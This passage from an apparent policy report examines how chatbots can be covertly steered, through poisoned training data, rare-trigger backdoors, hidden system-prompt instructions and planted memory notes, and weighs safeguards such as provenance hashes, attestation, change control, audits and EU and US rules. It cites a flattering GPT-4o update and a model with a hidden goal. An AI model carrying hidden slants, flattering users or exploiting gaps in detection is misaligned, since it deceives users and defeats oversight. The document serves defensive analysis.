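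These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots are about to decide elections, but weaker reasons to dismiss the problem, because most of them concern political argument. People tend to resist persuasion about politics because they already have firm views. Few have firm views about which painkiller, accounting program or insurance policy to choose, and they ask a chatbot about these because they want advice. When the chatbot in the book experiment tried to sell sponsored titles, about three times as many people picked one as would have by chance.

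### What a large public notices

A model with many users also has many people who can spot its faults. Users noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa within hours, and OpenAI began correcting its flattering model within days of finishing the release. A chatbot with a thousand users might have kept behaving this way for months.

How likely users are to expose a change in a model depends on how many people see it and how strange it looks. Suppose one affected user in 100,000 posts about an odd answer. If the change affects 100 million people, about 1,000 will post, and journalists will soon hear of it. If it affects 10,000 people, there is only about a 10% chance that anyone will post, and the company might reasonably attribute a single report to an ordinary error. Most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude are also private, unlike Grok's posts on X, so users can't see that others are getting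 the same odd answer.

Public attention therefore protects fairly well against crude changes that affect many people. It does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger, since almost nobody will ever set it off. It also doesn't help much against targeted manipulation, such as a note planted in the memory a model keeps about one person or a slant that appears only for users with certain politics, because those users have nothing to compare their answers with.

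A small bias can escape notice even if it affects everyone. Suppose a chatbot recommends one of two equally good painkillers 52% of the time instead of 50%, and 10 million people ask. The favoured brand gets 200,000 extra recommendations, but each answer looks reasonable, so no user has reason to complain. A tester would first have to suspect a bias in painkiller recommendations, and would then need around 10,000 answers to measure a difference that small.

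## Safeguards and rules, and what each can verify

A developer can promise that it filters its training data, hides no instructions from users and reviews every change to its chatbot. People outside the company can currently confirm very little of this. European and American rules now require companies to disclose more, but mostly in documents the companies write themselves.

### Records of where training data came from

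A careful developer records each document's web address, its download date, the filters it passed, and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If someone later discovers false pages about a painkiller, the developer can look up which models, if any, it trained on them.

These records are more useful to outsiders if the developer can't rewrite them. To ensure this, the developer can combine the hashes of all the documents into a single hash and publish it before training starts. The published hash reveals nothing about the documents, but an auditor who later gets access to the data can recompute it and confirm that the documents haven't changed since. This still doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that data and nothing else. To check that, the auditor would have to repeat the training, which would be far too expensive for a leading model.

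Developers can also filter out known propaganda sites before training, which takes less work than fixing a model afterward. DFRLab argues that a developer can block a bad site in search results but must fully retrain a model that has learned from it. The second claim is too pessimistic, since further training on clean text weakened or removed some of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

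A blocklist can exclude only addresses that somebody has identified, and Waight and colleagues found most of the copied Chinese state text outside known government and news sites. If a developer published its blocklist, outsiders could check whether it excluded newspapers for political reasons, but propagandists could also see which of their addresses were blocked.

Outsiders can search Common Crawl, as DFRLab did, but not the companies' private datasets.

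### What the European training summaries show

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The European Commission's official text, *Article 53*, exempts most free and open-source models from the documentation duties but not from publishing the summary.

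The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must include in the summary. It covers every stage of training, including post-training, but in little detail. Developers report the amount of text as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The amounts for two models in the middle range could differ by a factor of 10,000. Developers don't have to give the proportions of different sources, so readers can't tell from a summary how much weight a source had.

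Developers have to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled themselves, ranked by amount of content. But they don't have to list the websites inside a public dataset that someone else compiled. For a large dataset such as Common Crawl, they only have to give its name and a link. A developer could therefore train a model on thousands of Pravda pages from Common Crawl without mentioning Pravda in the summary.

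An outsider who knew which monthly release of Common Crawl a developer had used could at least search that release. But in August 2026, the Dublin research group AIAL found that most developers named Common Crawl without saying which version. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), none of them listed the specific websites they had crawled, although the template requires it. The group also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation.

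By December, AIAL had found 80 summaries and believed that summaries for another 46 models were missing. Some of those models may not need their own, because one summary can cover several models trained on the same content. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
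| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

These grades depend on AIAL's own scoring method, but the high marks for Apertus and several other small projects show that a developer can produce a good summary. The threat of fines seems to have helped. In March 2026, five months before enforcement began, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that none of the leading developers had published a summary.

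The Commission kept the requirements loose partly to protect trade secrets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complains that the Commission weakened the group's proposal for exact figures on the size and composition of datasets. The risk that rivals could copy a developer's exact mixture is a fair reason to keep it secret, but a weaker reason to withhold which version of a public archive the developer used. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

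Even a complete summary would not reveal some of the manipulation described earlier, because developers don't have to name the pages their chatbots retrieve while answering. The Commission acknowledges that these pages can significantly influence the answers. It also says it will supervise the summaries without checking whether a developer used specific content. A summary is more useful for tracing influence between models, because developers must name any publicly available model whose answers they trained on. A company could use the summary to learn that a model was trained on DeepSeek's answers, and then test it for DeepSeek's political limits.

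### Published rules and system prompts

Published rules and system prompts describe how a chatbot should behave. A published system prompt is more precise than a specification such as OpenAI's, because it contains the actual wording.

A published prompt doesn't prove that the chatbot is running it. Outsiders can read the Grok prompts that xAI posts on GitHub but can't see everything Grok receives, which in July 2025 included instructions from other code. A prompt also doesn't show what post-training has built into the weights. If xAI trained Grok to favour one party, that slant would remain even if the published prompt were genuine and neutral.

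Outsiders can do a rough check if the developer sells access to the same model without its standing instructions. They add the published prompt themselves, put the same questions to this version and to the public chatbot, and compare the answers. Suppose they ask for a painkiller *n* times in each version and count how often one brand comes first. If the two versions behave identically, the difference between the two shares will stay within this margin about 95% of the time:

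*margin ≈ 1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ n)*

With 1,000 answers from each version, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points. A larger difference suggests something besides the published prompt is affecting the public chatbot. That could be a hidden instruction or something harmless, such as a newer version of the model. If the testers found no difference, they would still know little about subjects they hadn't asked about.

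### Proving which prompt is running

A developer can make it hard to rewrite the history of its prompts by keeping a signed log. Each entry contains a prompt, the time it took effect and a code that depends on all the earlier entries:

*code for this entry = hash(this entry + code for the previous entry)*

The company signs each code with a secret key and publishes the signed code, and outsiders keep copies. If the company later alters an old prompt, every code from that point on changes and no longer matches the copies. GitHub's history works similarly, but it doesn't guarantee that the company has recorded every change. The log proves what the company claimed to be running at a given time, but the company could still run something else.

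Attestation would link the claim to the running system. A special chip in the server computes a hash of the software as it loads, including the weights and the system prompt, and signs the result with a key that the chip's maker built in. The user's app compares this hash with the one in the public log and sends the question only if they match. Apple uses a version of this for some of its AI features that run on remote servers, so the method can work for many users.

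The company could publish only the hash, without the prompt or the weights, and users could still confirm that they were getting the version that an independent auditor had examined. If an employee secretly added a line to the prompt, the hash would change and every app would detect it.

However, attestation only proves that a system is the one the developer described. A model with a backdoor would pass if the backdoor was there when the developer computed the hash. Users would also have to trust the chip's maker. Retrieved pages and notes in memory differ from one conversation to the next, so the developer couldn't include them in a fixed hash. Attestation would therefore be most useful against secret changes to a system that someone had already checked.

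### Controlling changes

Companies can make secret changes harder by requiring two people to approve every change. This works best if the software enforces the rule by rejecting any prompt that two authorised employees haven't signed. Otherwise, someone can bypass the review, as happened at xAI in May 2025, according to Neowin (2025).

Two-person approval doesn't protect the public from the company. If the owner wants a chatbot to favour his politics, he can find two employees to approve the change. Outsiders also can't tell whether two people approved a change unless an auditor inspects the records or the company publishes both signatures.

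Change logs are easier for outsiders to use. If a chatbot starts recommending a different painkiller, a tester can check whether the company reported a change that day. If the log lists none, the tester can ask the company about that specific recommendation, though new web pages might have caused it. These logs depend on the company noticing its own changes. OpenAI took 25 days to explain its accidental cut to one model's reasoning time.

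In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and watches for problems. If OpenAI started with 1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users, 12 million people would get the new version. If, as before, one affected user in 100,000 posted about an odd answer, there would be about 120 posts, probably enough to notice while the other 99% of users still had the old version.

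But the developer also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's small user trial didn't stop the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and a staged release with the same measurements would have led to the same mistake.

### Outside evaluators, public audits and researchers

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators with this access could inspect weights, training data and approval records, none of which the public can see. In an Anthropic auditing experiment, only the teams with access to the model's weights and training data found its hidden goal.

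How much the public learns from these evaluators depends on the terms they work under. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't warn users about a hidden instruction it finds, and one whose contract the company can cancel has a reason to soften its findings. Evaluators may also spend their time on dangers such as cyberattacks and never test whether the chatbot favours certain products or politicians. The accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

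Anyone can audit a chatbot's public answers without the company's permission. Since answers vary with the language and the model changes often, a useful audit has to cover many languages and run repeatedly. For example, testers could put 200 questions to five chatbots in all 24 official EU languages, five times each:

*200 × 5 × 24 × 5 = 120,000 answers*

That is about four times as many answers as NATO's StratCom centre collected in its Latvian and Swedish election tests. It is a lot of work for a volunteer but not for a public broadcaster or a regulator. Repeating the audit every month would show when a slant appeared, though not who had caused it.

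Auditors also have to decide how many of their questions to publish. If they keep them all secret, nobody else can check the work, which was one of the complaints about NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network. But a developer can train its model to answer published questions well. A sensible compromise is to publish each month's questions afterwards and write new ones for the next round, except for a few that stay secret and are reused so that results can be compared between rounds.

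Independent researchers have full access only to open-weight models. With closed models, they can usually do little more than send messages and read the answers. A developer could let them run approved tests on its own computers, where they could examine the model's internal activity without getting a copy of the weights. The developer would still decide which tests to approve, though ideally an independent body would do so.

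### What the European Commission can inspect

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered access to one of its cybersecurity models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can now demand access to a model and evaluate it, either to investigate systemic risks or to check compliance with the law when the developer's documents aren't enough to establish it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's availability and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

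*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives inspectors strong rights of access. They can request the model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it, and the same access as the company's employees. They may examine and change the system's state while they use it, which could let them study its internal activity. The European Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the inspectors' activity. Otherwise, the company could see which subjects they were testing and adjust the model before they finished.

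The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any shared ownership or management and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the law doesn't give other researchers the same access. The public would therefore depend on the Commission to explain what the experts found.

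The Commission could use these powers to look for a hidden slant or backdoor, but it isn't clear how easily it could open a case about slanted answers alone. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, includes harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole and mentions a model's reach, so a political slant in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly count. But the definition also ties the risk to a model's most advanced capabilities, and a company could argue that a slant is unrelated to them.

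Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

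None of these reported requests was about political or commercial slant. The Commission also has few people for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that size can investigate a few models closely, but it can't check every update of every chatbot.

Other parts of the AI Act apply to chatbots directly. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that manipulative or deceptive techniques have been banned since February 2025, with fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, and that since August 2026 companies have had to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the ban as covering *harmful* manipulation, so a chatbot that pushes one decent novel over another would probably fall outside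 it. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if a sponsor had paid for advice to take a dangerous tablet with beer. The disclosure rule wouldn't reveal either kind of steering.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, such as an AI system contributing to dozens of deaths. It doesn't cover slanted answers.

### Rules on political answers

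In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that applies only to models the US government buys. The White House budget office (OMB) guidance *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should carry it out. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

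That exception makes the rule partly about disclosure. A company could apparently sell the government an openly conservative or liberal chatbot, but not one with a hidden slant. Grok's secret February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would seem to break the rule.

However, an agency might not find such an instruction. The only items OMB requires agencies to request are an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency may also request system prompts, filters and the results of bias tests if it thinks it needs them. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* therefore overstates the guidance when it reports that vendors must measure and disclose political bias.

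An especially useful optional request would be to ask whether a developer has modified a model to comply with another government's rules. The answer could reveal the political limits in a Chinese model, but agencies would usually have to take the developer's word for it, because OMB also tells them to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there. The requirements also don't cover models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for putting the principles into its own contracts.

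Supporters argue that the public shouldn't pay for a chatbot that distorts facts for political reasons, which is hard to dispute. OMB's director, Russell Vought, presents the guidance as a way to increase trust in AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance doesn't prohibit any particular model and mainly requires vendors to provide information. A company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell to the government.

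Critics raise two objections. Hickok (2026) argues that the guidance is too weak, because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little about existing contracts. The other objection is that stronger guidance could be dangerous. The order's title names one side's politics as the problem, and the government that buys the model also decides whether its answers are neutral. If a politician makes a false claim, a truthful answer will help his opponents, and an agency under his control could call that answer partisan. The guidance lets agencies end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. To keep its contracts, a developer might change its model's answers for everybody, since maintaining a separate government version costs money.

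There is no evidence that this has happened, but a company would have good reason not to announce it. The risk would be smaller if agencies had to publish each complaint with the answer that prompted it, so outsiders could judge who was being partisan.

China's technical standard for generative AI calls for developers to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. This is quite a sensible defence against data poisoning, but the harmful material includes text that undermines "core socialist values" or national unity, so the same filter also removes political criticism. Rules from 2023 apply similar limits to chatbots' answers. The Chinese government says these limits protect national security and social stability.

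The European Commission's powers carry some of this risk too. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, on grounds that include a broadly defined public interest. It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act, which is a real limit, but officials could still pressure a developer by threatening to use this power. A rule that makes companies disclose how they steer their chatbots gives a government less room for abuse than one that lets officials decide which political answers are acceptable.

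### Five cases

The table applies these safeguards to five cases from earlier sections. Some entries are judgements about what would probably have happened, since few of the safeguards were in place at the time.

| Case | Data records and filters | Published rules and prompts | Change control | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in Common Crawl | Filters could have kept known sites out of training; European summaries would have missed them | Missed | Missed | Revealed by searching the public archive, but not whether developers used the pages |
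| Backdoor planted in pretraining | Filters might have prevented a crude one; they would probably have missed one hidden in well-written text | Missed, even with attestation | Missed, unless someone used the trigger during a staged release | Public audits would probably have missed it; evaluators with the weights might have revealed it |
| The BBC reporter's hot dog page | Training records and summaries missed it; a search blocklist would have worked only after someone reported the page | Missed, although a rule requiring independent sources might have prevented it | Missed, because the developer had changed nothing | An audit would have revealed it only by asking about that subject; the reporter revealed it himself |
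| Flattering GPT-4o update | Missed; a summary would have shown at most that OpenAI trained on user data | A rule against flattery helped people recognise the fault but didn't prevent it | A required test for flattery could have prevented it; the small user trial missed it | Users revealed it after release; evaluators with early access might have done so before |
| Grok in May 2025 | Missed | A published prompt alone could have missed it; attestation would have revealed the change | Two-person approval enforced by software would probably have prevented it | Users revealed it within hours |
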